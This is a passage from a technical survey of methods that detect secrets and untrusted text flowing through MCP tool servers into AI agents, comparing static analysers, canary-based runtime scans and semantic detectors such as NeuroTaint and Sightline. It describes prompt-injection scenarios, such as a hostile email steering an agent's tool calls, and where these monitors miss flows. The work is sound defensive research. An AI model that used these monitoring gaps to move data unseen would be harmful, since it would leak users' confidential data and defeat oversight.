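The smallest valid call leaves out `verbose`, so line 4 never runs and a scan finds no environment canary. A static analyser follows both branches of the `if`. Because line 4 adds `os.environ` to `text` and line 5 returns `text`, the analyser reports a static path from the environment to the tool result.

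The path may be infeasible. If line 3 read `if verbose and DEBUG_BUILD`, and the published package always set `DEBUG_BUILD` to false, line 4 could never run for users. An analyser without the setting's value would still report the path. A witness always reflects a feasible path, because the canary appeared in the output, but it covers only the inputs and configuration of one run.

| | Static path | Witness |
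|---|---|---|
| **What the tester needs** | Source code in a language the analyser supports | A server that starts and completes the call |
| **Code covered** | Every branch the analyser can follow | The branches that this run took |
| **Common false alarm** | A branch that can never run | Text that matches by accident |
| **Common miss** | A library or coding style for which the analyser has no rule | An untested branch or an unfamiliar encoding |

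A static analyser can also track transformed data. With a rule that the hash of a secret still depends on the secret, it can report the SHA-256 case that SandScope's text matching missed. The same kind of rule can produce unnecessary reports, such as one about a tool that returns only the length of a token.

### Finding the code behind each tool

Hou and colleagues built MCP-BiFlow, a static analyser that looks for request-side and return-side flows in MCP servers. It has to begin by working out which function runs when a client calls a given tool. Analysers for web applications can usually read this from a standard declaration above each function, but MCP servers vary more. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects by hand:

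| How the server connects a tool to its code | Python | JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration attached to the function | 54 | 30 |
| A separate registration call | 1 | 14 |
| One general handler that receives every call | 13 | 44 |
| Other or mixed styles | 32 | 12 |

An analyser that recognised only direct declarations could miss tools in nearly half of the Python projects and 70% of the others.

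MCP-BiFlow uses 10 known patterns to find code that publishes a tool's name to clients, and 16 to find code that routes a call to a particular function. The routing code may be a chain of `if` statements, a lookup table, or an expression that builds the function's name from the tool's name while the server runs. MCP-BiFlow then matches the results by tool name. If it finds routing code for a tool, it analyses the function which that code selects. Otherwise, it analyses the function from the published declaration.

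It also records which branch of a general handler belongs to which tool. Without that record, the arguments of one tool would appear to flow into the code of every other tool on the server.

This step matters a great deal in practice. Hou and colleagues switched it off and repeated the analysis on a set of findings they had already reviewed. The number of confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287. (These are individual findings, several of which may come from one server.)

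### Labels and propagation

MCP-BiFlow uses two taint labels, `req` for data from the caller's request and `ext` for data the server obtained elsewhere. The `ext` label covers network response bodies, file contents, output from other programs, git logs and Kubernetes pod logs. Hou and colleagues include sensitive internal data in their threat model, but their list of `ext` sources does not mention environment variables. On the weather tool, MCP-BiFlow should therefore label `reply.text`, which contains the service's answer, but it might not label the API key.

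The return-side sink is the value that each recovered tool function returns. MCP-BiFlow reports this value only if it depends on labelled data, so a tool that always returns "Done" produces no finding.

A label follows a value when the program assigns it to a variable, stores it in an object's field and reads it back, passes it to another function, or returns it from one. A response object that contains a labelled value also gets the label. When a labelled value reaches a sink, MCP-BiFlow treats its route as a candidate path.

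MCP-BiFlow works mostly by fixed rules, but it uses a language model when it is unclear whether a value still counts as outside data after the program has changed it, or whether a check in the code really stops an attacker. In the same test, removing the model from the step that identifies sources cut confirmed findings from 424 to 324. Removing it from the step that assesses checks left the 424 unchanged but moved 66 others from "rejected" to "unresolved", which means more work for the human reviewer.

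### From `response.text()` to the tool result

Hou and colleagues illustrate the analysis with `fetch_html`, a tool that downloads a web page. In simplified form, its code is:

```typescript
// in the general handler
if (name === "fetch_html") return Fetcher.html(args);

// in the Fetcher class
static async html(args) {
    const response = await this._fetch(args);
    let html = await response.text();
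    html = this.applyLengthLimits(html, args.max_length);
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: html }], isError: false };
}
```

The handler's `if` statement connects the name `fetch_html` to the function `Fetcher.html`. MCP-BiFlow marks that function's return value as a sink and works backward:

1. The `text` field of the result contains `html`.
2. The value of `html` came from `applyLengthLimits`, which received an earlier value of `html`.
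3. That earlier value came from `response.text()`.
4. `response.text()` reads the body of a downloaded page, so it has the label `ext`.

Searching only backward would collect everything that helps to build the result, including fixed strings. Searching only forward from the page would collect everything the page affects, including data that never reaches the result. MCP-BiFlow therefore searches in both directions and keeps the overlap:

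*I* = *F*(external sources) ∩ *B*(tool result)

*F* is everything that external data can reach, found by tracing forward, and *B* is everything that contributes to the tool result, found by tracing backward. If the tool also wrote the page's title to a log, the title would be in *F* but not in *B*, because the log does not feed the result. The fixed word `"text"` in the `type` field is in *B* but not in *F*. The variable `html` is in both, so it lies on a path from the page to the model.

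On the request side, MCP-BiFlow follows the address from the call's arguments through `_fetch` to the function that contacts the website. The code rejects private network addresses on the way. MCP-BiFlow records this check but keeps the `req` label because the caller still supplies the address.

Finally, MCP-BiFlow discards paths that have an effective guard, such as a strict list of permitted values, a check that a fully resolved file path lies inside an allowed folder, or a database interface that keeps values separate from commands. These guards all protect operations on the server. The return path in `fetch_html` has no comparable guard. `applyLengthLimits` only shortens the page, so the remaining text still comes from the page's author.

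The example comes from CVE-2025-65513, a vulnerability in the page-fetching server discussed earlier, and it's unclear whether MCP-BiFlow detects it. In their text, Hou and colleagues list it as one of two known cases that the analyser missed, because it could not follow arguments into a JavaScript function that unpacks them and fills in default values. Their results table, however, appears to list this case as detected and CVE-2026-2178 as missed. If the text is right, the request-side trace describes what the analyser should do, not what it did. This gap should not affect the return-side trace, which starts at `response.text()`, after the server has used the arguments.

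### Thirty of 32 known cases

Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow and four other analysers on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers:

| Analyser | Cases detected |
|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| CodeQL | 1 |

MCPScan is an MCP scanner that combines rules with a language model. Snyk Code is a commercial analyser that already recognises some MCP tools, and CodeQL is GitHub's system for searching code with queries. Semgrep did best when the mistake was visible in one place, but failed to track data that passed through helper functions. CodeQL ran with its default queries, which do not treat an MCP tool's arguments as untrusted or its return value as a sink.

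The comparison is somewhat unfair to MCPScan because the researchers considered several of the 32 cases outside its range, yet those cases still count against its total of 11. The benchmark also contains only vulnerable servers, so it measures recall but not how many false alarms the tools would raise.

The 30 detections are weaker evidence about return-side flows than they appear, because all 32 cases involve a request-side flow. Eight also send data back through a tool result, but none is a simple disclosure in which a tool reads a secret and returns it. Public vulnerability reports tend to describe an obvious harmful operation, such as running a command, so a benchmark that draws on them over-represents such operations.

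One of the detected cases is the `git_add` vulnerability from the previous section, which a run-time scanner could expose only by calling two tools in the right order. Static analysis doesn't require guessing that order. However, Hou and colleagues classify the case as request-side only, so the detected path presumably runs from the file-path argument to the file operation. It does not show how the private key later reaches the model through `git_diff_staged`.

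### What the 118 confirmed paths measure

Hou and colleagues then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 groups of candidate findings in 424 servers. In a first review they considered 278 groups reportable, rejected 216 and set 55 aside for further judgement. In 122 of the rejected groups, user input did not control the target of the request. The final review applied the stricter standard needed to report a vulnerability to a developer and confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers.

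About one candidate in five therefore survived. Hou and colleagues caution against reading this rate as the analyser's precision, because they designed the analyser to raise many candidates and then applied a demanding test. The rate does give an idea of how much work a static scan leaves for people.

All 118 paths end in an operation on the server:

| Where the path ends | Confirmed paths |
|---|---|
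| Running a command or other code | 111 |
| A database query | 5 |
| A request that the server sends to another address | 2 |

None of them counts as a pure disclosure to the model, so the study cannot show how often tools return secrets or private files. Such flows may not be rare, because Hou and colleagues reviewed the highest-risk outputs by hand, and a path that only returned text may have ranked below one that let a stranger run commands.

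The `search-solodit-mcp` server has a tool that downloads a security report from a public website, evaluates part of the response as program code, and returns the report's text to the model. Outside data reaches both the evaluation and the tool result. The evaluation is dangerous because it could run whatever code the website sent, whereas returning the text is the tool's purpose.

### MCPPrivacyDetector's six rules

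*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks specifically for leaks of credentials and personal data. Its analyser, MCPPrivacyDetector, runs on CodeQL with custom rules and covers Python, Go, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. CodeQL's single detection in the previous comparison therefore reflects its default queries more than its ability to follow data.

| Rule | What it looks for | Servers |
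|---|---|---|
| L1 | A secret written directly in the source code | 293 |
| L2 | Personal data, such as an email address, in a print or log statement | 628 |
| L3 | A password, token or key in a print or log statement | 1,110 |
| L4 | Code that reads a sensitive file, such as `.env` or a private key | 18 |
| L5 | Data from a sensitive file that reaches an outside request or a tool result | 10 |
| L6 | A sensitive variable that reaches an outside request or a tool result | 43 |

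One server can trigger several rules. L1 and L4 identify sources, L2 and L3 identify exposure through local output, and L5 and L6 cover data that crosses the server's boundary. Yan and colleagues also discuss exceptions, which can carry a secret into an error message, but none of the six rules specifically covers them. An exception would have to count under L5 or L6 as some other "externally exposed output location".

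The rules rely heavily on names, so they can flag `tokens_used` as sensitive along with `api_key`, even though `tokens_used` usually just counts how much text a model has processed. MCPPrivacyDetector therefore filters out common harmless patterns before it follows the data. It drops `len(secret)`, for example, because the length of a secret reveals little.

The list of excluded patterns also includes `str(...)`, `repr(...)` and `hex(...)`, which may be too broad. In Python, `str(token)` returns the complete token if it is already a string, and anyone can reverse hex encoding. SandScope has a decoder for it. A filter that removes every such call would suppress real leaks as well as false alarms.

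### Log leaks and values returned to the model

MCPPrivacyDetector flagged 1,317 of 10,655 servers (12.4%). Yan and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 flagged servers and confirmed leaks in 192, a precision of 96%. They also report seeing no false negatives, but recall is unknown because the sample included only flagged servers and so could not contain any that the analyser missed.

The 12.4% figure mostly reflects logging. Only L5 and L6 follow data to a tool result, and together they flagged at most 53 servers (fewer if some triggered both), which is 4% of the flagged servers and 0.5% of all servers in the study. The other 1,264 or more had a secret in the code, a sensitive file read, or personal data or credentials in local output. Writing a token to a log is a security problem, and an agent may later read that log, but the finding doesn't show that the model received the token.

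Even 53 overstates the number of servers found returning secrets to the model, because L5 and L6 also cover outgoing web requests. In one of the paper's case studies, a server reads an API key for Brave, a search service, and puts it in the header of its requests. Yan and colleagues treat this as a leak because the key leaves the computer, but a program normally has to send an API key to the service that issued it. The third line of the weather tool does the same, and it would be a leak under L6 even if the tool never returned an error message.

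The other two case studies involve a token in a debug log and a key printed to standard output, so none of the three shows a value returned to the model. The 96% precision figure also describes how well the analyser recognises careless logging, because a random sample of 200 flagged servers would contain about eight of the 53 at most. The actual number of servers that return secrets could be lower than 53 because of the web requests, or higher because of leaks that the rules miss.

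### Static scans that do not follow data

Some static scanners do not trace data flows. One example is the string search in the January version of *MCP-SandboxScan*, which missed both scenarios in the comparison, including the file secret described earlier. Two scenarios are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Language support can matter as much as the method. Huang and colleagues tested the scanner mcp-sec-audit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not properly parse. A static tool may therefore report no findings only because it could not properly parse the code.

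SandScope also derives some of its capability labels from source code. When a server will not start, SandScope searches the server's code for tool registrations. It found 588 of its 1,127 labelled tools this way, in 36 repositories. A tester can use the labels to decide which broken servers are worth repairing.

### Code analysis with checks at run time

A static path can also be grounds for blocking an operation. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a tool's developer runs an analyser over the tool's code and publishes a short summary of what the tool can do to files and networks. The agent's client program compares this summary with the user's policy before each call.

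In one example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but its code also sends usage statistics over the network, including the size of the text. The summary lists three data flows: from the file path to a file write, from the text to a file write, and from the text to a network connection. If the user is working on confidential code and the policy forbids network use, the client refuses the call.

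The summary shows that the tool writes to a file but not where, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. A strict client would therefore have to refuse every write. To avoid this, Adam and colleagues ask the developer to wrap the operation in a small function that checks the actual path against rules sent by the client. A second pass of the analyser verifies that every file and network operation has a wrapper and that the tool's code cannot alter the rules.

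They built a prototype for tools written in Rust and tested it with one server in three situations. Each had an acceptable version and a harmful one, for example publishing a project whose settings file did or did not contain a secret key:

| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
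| The static summary alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The summary with run-time checks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The test illustrates the design but doesn't measure its reliability, because Adam and colleagues chose the situations and assumed that a suitable policy already existed for each call. Tool developers would have to change their code, and a remote server would need special hardware to prove that it was running the code the analyser had examined. Python and JavaScript, the languages of most MCP servers, are also harder to analyse than Rust.

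The checks cover file and network access but not the text a tool returns. They could keep a private key from the model by blocking access to its file. The weather tool would be harder to stop, because the key is already in the process's environment and the tool needs the network to work. A policy that let it contact the weather service would also let it return the error message.

### What a combined scan would add

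The best evidence for combining static analysis with observed runs comes from request-side flows. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first uses CodeQL with custom queries to find paths from a tool's arguments to functions that run commands, open files or send web requests, and matches each path to its tool. A language model agent then calls that tool in a test environment while hooks in the server record whether the test data reaches the predicted function. If it doesn't, the system uses the record to adjust its next attempt.

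In a scan of 39,884 repositories, this process found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed each one at runtime. On a benchmark of 130 vulnerable and 130 harmless servers, it detected 120 of the vulnerable ones (92%) and flagged none of the harmless ones. That recall is inflated because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers came from VIPER-MCP's own scan. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to vulnerability types the system does not cover, so all ten were probably among the other 63 servers. If so, the system detected 53 of those 63, or 84%.

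The static stage guided the runs. When Sun and colleagues removed the step that matches each path to a tool, detections fell from 120 to 85. Running the servers took most of the time, averaging 813 seconds per server compared with 83 seconds for the static analysis.

VIPER-MCP does not cover information disclosure, so its error rates do not carry over to return-side flows. *MCP-SandboxScan* named a combined static and dynamic pipeline as future work in January, and the June evaluation does not include one. The method would be straightforward to apply to `read_report`, though. The static path identifies the tool, the source and the condition, so a tester knows to put a canary in the environment, set `verbose` to true and search the returned text. The result can then turn out in four ways:

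| | The run produced a witness | The run produced no witness |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyser found a path** | The flow is real, and the path points to the code to repair | The path may be infeasible, or the run may have missed it |
| **The analyser found no path** | The flow is real, and the analyser probably lacks a rule | Neither method found a flow, but one may still exist |

A tester needs to investigate a path without a witness further before dismissing it. The tester can add a hook, as VIPER-MCP does, to see whether the line that adds the secret ran. If the line did not run, the tester needs to change the arguments or the configuration. If it did run, the tool may have hashed or encrypted the value, which a second run with a different canary can reveal.

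A witness for which the analyser found no path can help find leaks in other servers. Suppose a scan of the weather tool finds the key in an error message, but the analyser could not trace it through the `requests` library. A programmer can add a rule that `reply.url` contains the request's parameters. The analyser can then look for the same mistake in thousands of other Python servers, including those nobody has managed to start.

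## Summaries and paraphrases: flows that text matching misses

Some tools pass a file through a language model before returning a result. The model can reword the file so that a scanner finds no matching text. A static analyser can't trace the flow either, because there are no program statements to follow inside the model.

Suppose a confidential memo contains this sentence:

> Northgate will close its Leeds plant in March and dismiss 230 workers.

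A tool might return it in four ways:

| What the tool returns | What remains of the sentence | Would SandScope find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence itself | The exact words | Yes |
| "Northgate fermera son usine de Leeds en mars et licenciera 230 salariés." | The full meaning, in French | No |
| "The company plans job cuts at a British site." | The main point | No |
| "Yes", in answer to "Does the memo mention redundancies?" | One decision | No |

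The last column assumes the 16- and 24-character snippets from the earlier example. A shorter snippet such as `Northgate` would match the French version, but it would also match every other document that mentions the company. A canary in the memo may not help either, because a model summarising the memo is likely to leave out a random string.

The first row shows copied content. The translation and the summary keep the meaning without the original words. In the last row, the memo only influences which of two answers the model gives, but a reader who sees "Yes" still learns that jobs are at risk. Influence also matters for integrity, because a hostile email can make an agent call a different tool without any of the email's text appearing in that call.

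Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, reconstructed model calls from open-source Python programs and compared 8,119 inputs with the outputs. The model copied whole phrases or sentences from 33.1% of the inputs, paraphrased 13.6% and turned 4.5% into a yes-or-no decision. One input could fall into several categories. Another 7.0% left no visible trace. Text matching could therefore often detect a flow, but it would miss many others.

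### Before and after the tool result

A tool can reword data before returning it. A `summarise_file` tool might send the memo to a model and return the summary. The agent's own model then receives the information about the job cuts, but SandScope reports no witness.

The model can also reword or translate text after receiving it. Suppose an ordinary `read_file` tool returns the sentence verbatim, and the agent then emails a French version to a supplier. SandScope would correctly report a witness for the file tool, but the witness would not show what the agent did with the sentence. To trace that, an analyst has to treat the tool result as a source and the arguments of later tool calls as sinks.

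The simplest way to track data through a model is to assume that every input affects every output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output has to take the labels of all its inputs. Once a confidential memo is in the context, even a reply about lunch counts as confidential. Researchers call this spread of unnecessary labels "label creep".

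*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses such labels while an agent runs. FIDES labels data for confidentiality and integrity and checks a policy before each sensitive tool call. To limit label creep, it can store a tool result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can then extract a specific item, such as a yes-or-no answer, in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the agent benchmark AgentDojo. It can block an email because the memo might have influenced it, without having to establish that it did.

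### How NeuroTaint traces a flow

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to detect from an agent's log whether a particular tool result influenced a later tool call.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph, a record of where data came from. Each node is a tool call, and the edges carry labels that identify the original source. If the agent saves the memo's contents to long-term memory on Monday, NeuroTaint saves the label with them. When the agent retrieves them on Thursday to write a report, NeuroTaint restores the label. It doesn't count the retrieval as a finding yet, because the agent may not use what it retrieved.

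When the agent calls a sink such as `send_email`, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with every source that the graph connects to the call. It tries four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. It searches for a canary that it added to the end of the source text.
2. It measures how much of the text the source and the argument share in the same order, as a fraction of the shorter one. The threshold is 0.15.
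3. It converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes their cosine similarity. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group separately, so that one relevant paragraph does not get lost in a long page.

Cai and colleagues expect the canary to survive most summaries, but a summary that drops the end of a document would drop the canary too. The implementation of the second test also needs to be stricter than its formula. The formula uses the longest common subsequence, which can skip characters. The letters of a short word such as "report" appear in order on almost any long page, so if NeuroTaint compared single characters this way, it would flag nearly every short argument.

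On the Northgate memo, the embedding test could link the sentence to the English summary. The French version may be harder to link because the embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is mainly for English. The answer "Yes" contains too little meaning to compare with anything.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint runs a causal check. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still make the same call. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. This resembles the two-run comparison described earlier, except that a model predicts the second run. The model also supplies the confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability.

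NeuroTaint's check replaces one source at a time. If two emails both contain an instruction to forward an invoice, the agent might still forward it after the check replaces either one, so NeuroTaint could miss the influence of both.

### TaintBench: 400 scenarios in 20 frameworks

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, source data is meant to reach or influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and counted it as detected if the detector flagged at least three runs.

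| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES, as adapted for the test | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and is low if either of them is low. The results by type of scenario are more informative:

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
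| Retained meaning, including reuse in later sessions | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| A relevant fragment in a longer text | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on a choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow, ordinary case | 180 | 179 | 86 |
| No flow, but source and sink share a topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| No flow, but the model already knew the answer | 6 | 5 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 112 of the 125 flows that involved retained meaning or influence. Exact matching would miss most of these flows. But NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sink merely shared a topic. If all 200 harmless scenarios had been like these, its precision would have been about 48%. Shared topics are common in real work. An agent that researches factory closures and then writes about them will often produce text that resembles a page it did not use.

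NeuroTaint's developers also wrote the benchmark's labels. Two of them reviewed all 400 scenario templates and finalized the labels before computing any scores, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards. The frameworks use versions of the same templates, so the benchmark is less varied than 400 scenarios suggests. The detector also used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If these are the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint's settings contained information about the right answers, and its near-perfect score on ordinary cases is weaker evidence of its accuracy.

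The labels also describe each scenario's intended behaviour, not what happened in a particular run. When Cai and colleagues switched the agent's model to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. They attribute this at least partly to the stronger model refusing some attacks before any data reached the sink. The benchmark still counts such a run as a missed flow, so its recall figures depend on the agent's behaviour as well as the detector's errors.

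### Was FIDES a fair baseline?

The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence that NeuroTaint is better, because FIDES allows or blocks tool calls, whereas TaintBench tests whether a system detects flows. To compare FIDES with NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues gave FIDES the same list of sources and sinks and counted a path between a source and a sink as a detection.

Half of the scenarios contain a flow, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. FIDES had an F1 of only 0.522. Because FIDES gives every output the labels of all its inputs, it should behave much like that detector within a single session, with many false alarms and few misses. But the adapted version missed 6 of the 15 flows in which the agent copied a canary exactly. It also flagged nothing in four frameworks, which suggests that the adaptation did not work there. Without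 those four, its F1 would be about 0.58.

Some of FIDES's misses reflect a limit of run-time labels. It found only 5 of 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, because its labels disappeared when a session ended. NeuroTaint saved its labels and found 28. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of flows.

### Sightline: which inputs reach a model's output

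A program that calls a model usually fills in a template, such as `Summarise {memo} for {reader}`, where the parts in braces are placeholders. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that estimates which placeholders reach the output of a recorded call. A placeholder reaches the output if the model copies or transforms its content, or if the content determines a decision, so the "Yes" about redundancies would count.

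The test of Sightline used calls from 2,103 families of repositories (a repository and its copies). Between 12% and 14% of the placeholders did not reach the output, depending on which of four models answered. The model had ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. Labelling every output with every input is therefore correct for most placeholders, but it adds an unnecessary label for about one in eight.

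Sightline uses attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text in a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer contains many attention heads. As the model produces each piece of the output, every head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far. Sightline adds up the weight on a placeholder *S*:

*m*(*S*) = Σ *a*ᵢ, over every position *i* in *S*

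For each head, it records the average and highest value of this sum over the whole output, and the placeholder's share of the weight on the prompt. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, has 1,152 heads, which gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder.

Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to a placeholder can affect a transformer's output only through attention. However, a head can give a placeholder a lot of weight without changing the output, and a placeholder with little weight can still affect it. Sightline therefore uses a statistical model, trained on labelled calls, to convert the attention figures into a score.

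Sightline then sets a threshold for a chosen miss rate. For a 1% target and labelled calls from 1,000 repository families, it randomly picks one true flow from each family and uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. A true flow from a new family then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, as long as the new programs resemble the old ones.

At that setting, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary ones, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It needs access to a model's internals, but for a closed model, an open one can process the recorded prompt and output with similar accuracy.

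The 1% is an average, and flows into short, confident answers are harder to detect. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues set each method to miss 5% of flows overall. Among the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident, Sightline missed 10.1%, while the method in *GIF* (2026), which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, missed 27.4%. Once a model is almost certain to answer "Yes", small changes to the memo hardly affect that probability, even if the memo determined the answer.

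The error rates also depend on how the researchers made the data. Three commercial language models labeled which placeholders reached the output. Their labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another model generated most of the placeholder values from the surrounding code, because the researchers could not run thousands of applications with real accounts. To test Sightline without these labels, the researchers also planted unique values in prompts. Sightline detected all 476 cases in which the output repeated one.

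Sightline also gives its result for a placeholder as a whole. If the template inserts a ten-page memo, Sightline can report that the memo reached the summary, but not whether the sentence about Leeds did.

### Permissive label propagation

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) also try to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output, but their system may regenerate the output.

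Suppose the context contains the confidential memo and a public press release, and the user asks for Northgate's address. The model first answers with both documents available. The system then measures how well the model predicts the same answer from the press release alone. It accepts the smaller context if

*U*(answer | both documents) − *U*(answer | press release) ≤ *λ*

*U* measures how well the model predicts the answer, and *λ* is the largest drop in *U* that the operator will accept. If the press release is enough, the model writes a new answer from it alone, and the system labels that answer public.

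Testing every combination of documents quickly becomes impractical, so the system groups documents by label. With just two labels, public and confidential, it only needs to test the public group. Across three datasets, it found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the cautious label in at least 50%.

If Sightline wrongly removes a label, the existing answer may still contain confidential information. With Siddiqui and colleagues' system, the model writes a new answer without the memo whenever the system decides the memo was unnecessary, so the likely result of a wrong decision is a worse answer. However, this system works only before the answer leaves it, so it can't establish whether an email the agent sent last week drew on the memo.

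Writing a new answer also avoids a problem with duplicated information. If the memo and the press release both give the address, removing the memo doesn't change the answer, even if the model copied the address from there. Xu and colleagues tested methods that remove one input and measure the effect. When they added two more copies of a value, these methods' scores for distinguishing the real source from unrelated text fell to between 54.0 and 68.8, where 50 is chance. Sightline scored at least 99.0. With Siddiqui and colleagues' method, it doesn't matter which copy the model used at first, because the new answer comes from the public one.

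### Evidence that is harder to check

Semantic methods find flows that SandScope cannot, but their findings are harder to verify. A reader can check a SandScope witness by comparing two strings. If NeuroTaint reports a similarity of 0.63 between a memo and an email, the reader has to study both texts and decide whether the email used the memo or only discussed the same subject. A different embedding model or threshold might not have flagged the pair.

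A language model's judgement can be even harder to verify. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a language model to compare protected records with a proposed output, partly because embedding similarity works poorly on short outputs. The model returns only SAFE or BLOCKED so that it cannot leak the records in an explanation, but this also leaves reviewers with no reasoning to examine.

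A tester who can rerun the tool can get stronger evidence by changing the facts in the source. To test the summary or the translation, the tester can replace Leeds with an invented town and look for the new name. To test the yes-or-no answer, the tester can write a second memo that says the plant will stay open and keep its staff, then ask the same question about each version several times. Models can give different answers to identical inputs, so one change from "Yes" to "No" proves little. Ten "Yes" answers with the original and ten "No" answers with the altered memo would be stronger evidence, and another person could repeat the experiment without relying on a similarity score.

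## Reading a witness report and judging whether a flow is a fault

A witness shows that planted text reached a place the model would normally read. Someone still has to decide whether that matters, often without having run the scan. They need a record detailed enough to let them check the match, repeat the call and work out who could be harmed.

### A complete witness record

The record below is an example with fictional values, based on the five-line weather tool and its canaries. *MCP-SandboxScan* lists the details marked "SandScope" among the contents of a report. The other details are additions that another person would need to repeat the run.

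| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Environment variable `WEATHER_API_KEY` | SandScope |
| Sink type | Text in a tool result | SandScope |
| JSONPath | `$.result.content[0].text` | SandScope |
| Matched snippet | `ENVq7x2Kd90vT` | SandScope |
| Matching strategy | `exact-substring` | SandScope |
| Confidence | High | SandScope |
| Call, from the transcript | `get_weather` with `{"city": "ARGt6Hn35RbJs"}` | SandScope |
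| Result, from the transcript | `Request failed: https://weather.example/v1?q=ARGt6Hn35RbJs&key=ENVq7x2Kd90vT` | SandScope |
| Execution outcome | The server started and the call finished without a timeout | SandScope |
| Server | `weather-server` 1.4.2, with its launch command and library versions | Added |
| Test data | Every variable, file and argument the tester supplied | Added |
| Outside service | Refused the key with status 401 | Added |
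| Scanner | Version, snippet lengths and decoders | Added |
| Repeat run | A new canary appeared in the same field and the old one was gone | Added |
| Host | Not tested | Added |

The record should include the weather service's reply because the leak depends on it. If the service is offline when a second tester repeats the call, the `requests` library will raise an exception before the tool builds its own message, and the result may look quite different. The last row shows that nobody has checked what a host forwards to the model.

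Repeating a run takes little time once a server works. In the June study, the median shallow scan took 3.2 seconds from start to finish, but the slowest 5% took more than 24 seconds, mainly because their servers were slow to build and start.

### Confidence labels and duplicates

Under the January rules, a match on the full canary gets a high confidence label. If the tool had cut its message off after `ENVq7x2K`, a match on that prefix would get a low confidence label, even though the five random characters after the fixed letters `ENV` are very unlikely to appear by chance. A reader should therefore look at the snippet itself and consider how many of its characters the tester chose at random.

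The label is also unrelated to how serious the flow is. In the example, the city name matches as completely as the API key but is harmless.

How the reader checks the finding depends on the matching strategy. They can search the result for the snippet if the strategy is `exact-substring`, but they have to decode the relevant part first if it is `base64-decoded`.

SandScope's January version keeps one record for each pair of source and sink, so the two canaries in the weather error produce two records. If the server also copied the message into `structuredContent`, a single `return` statement would produce four records. This repetition may partly explain why nine dedicated MCP servers produced 55 of the June study's 60 witnesses.

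Someone who wants to count faults can group records by server version, tool and source, then check the code to see which records come from the same statement. The grouping key should not include the canary, because it changes with every run and would make an old fault look new.

### Witnesses, network observations and declared capabilities

A SandScope report lists witnesses separately from observed network activity and from the capability labels it gives to tools. A report on the weather tool might contain a witness for the key, an observed connection to `weather.example` and the label "network access".

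The separation prevents unsupported claims about what a tool sent. SandScope labelled 94 tools in its study as handling credentials or other secrets. If one of them also contacts an outside server during a scan, the label and the connection aren't enough to establish that it sent credentials there. Establishing that requires finding a canary in the request.

A connection without a network label does not prove that the developer described the tool badly, because SandScope may have misclassified a good description.

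### Keeping real secrets out of the report

A report that quotes a real API key leaks the key again. Developers attach reports to public issues, save them in build logs and send them to colleagues. They may also ask an agent to sort the findings, which would put the key into another model's context. If the test uses a canary instead of a real key, the report can quote the exact match without exposing a real secret.

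A report can still contain real data even when the tester has planted canaries. A tool that lists environment variables will return the canary along with everything else in the environment, and all of it will appear in the transcript. The tester should therefore start the server with only test data and the few ordinary settings it needs in its environment.

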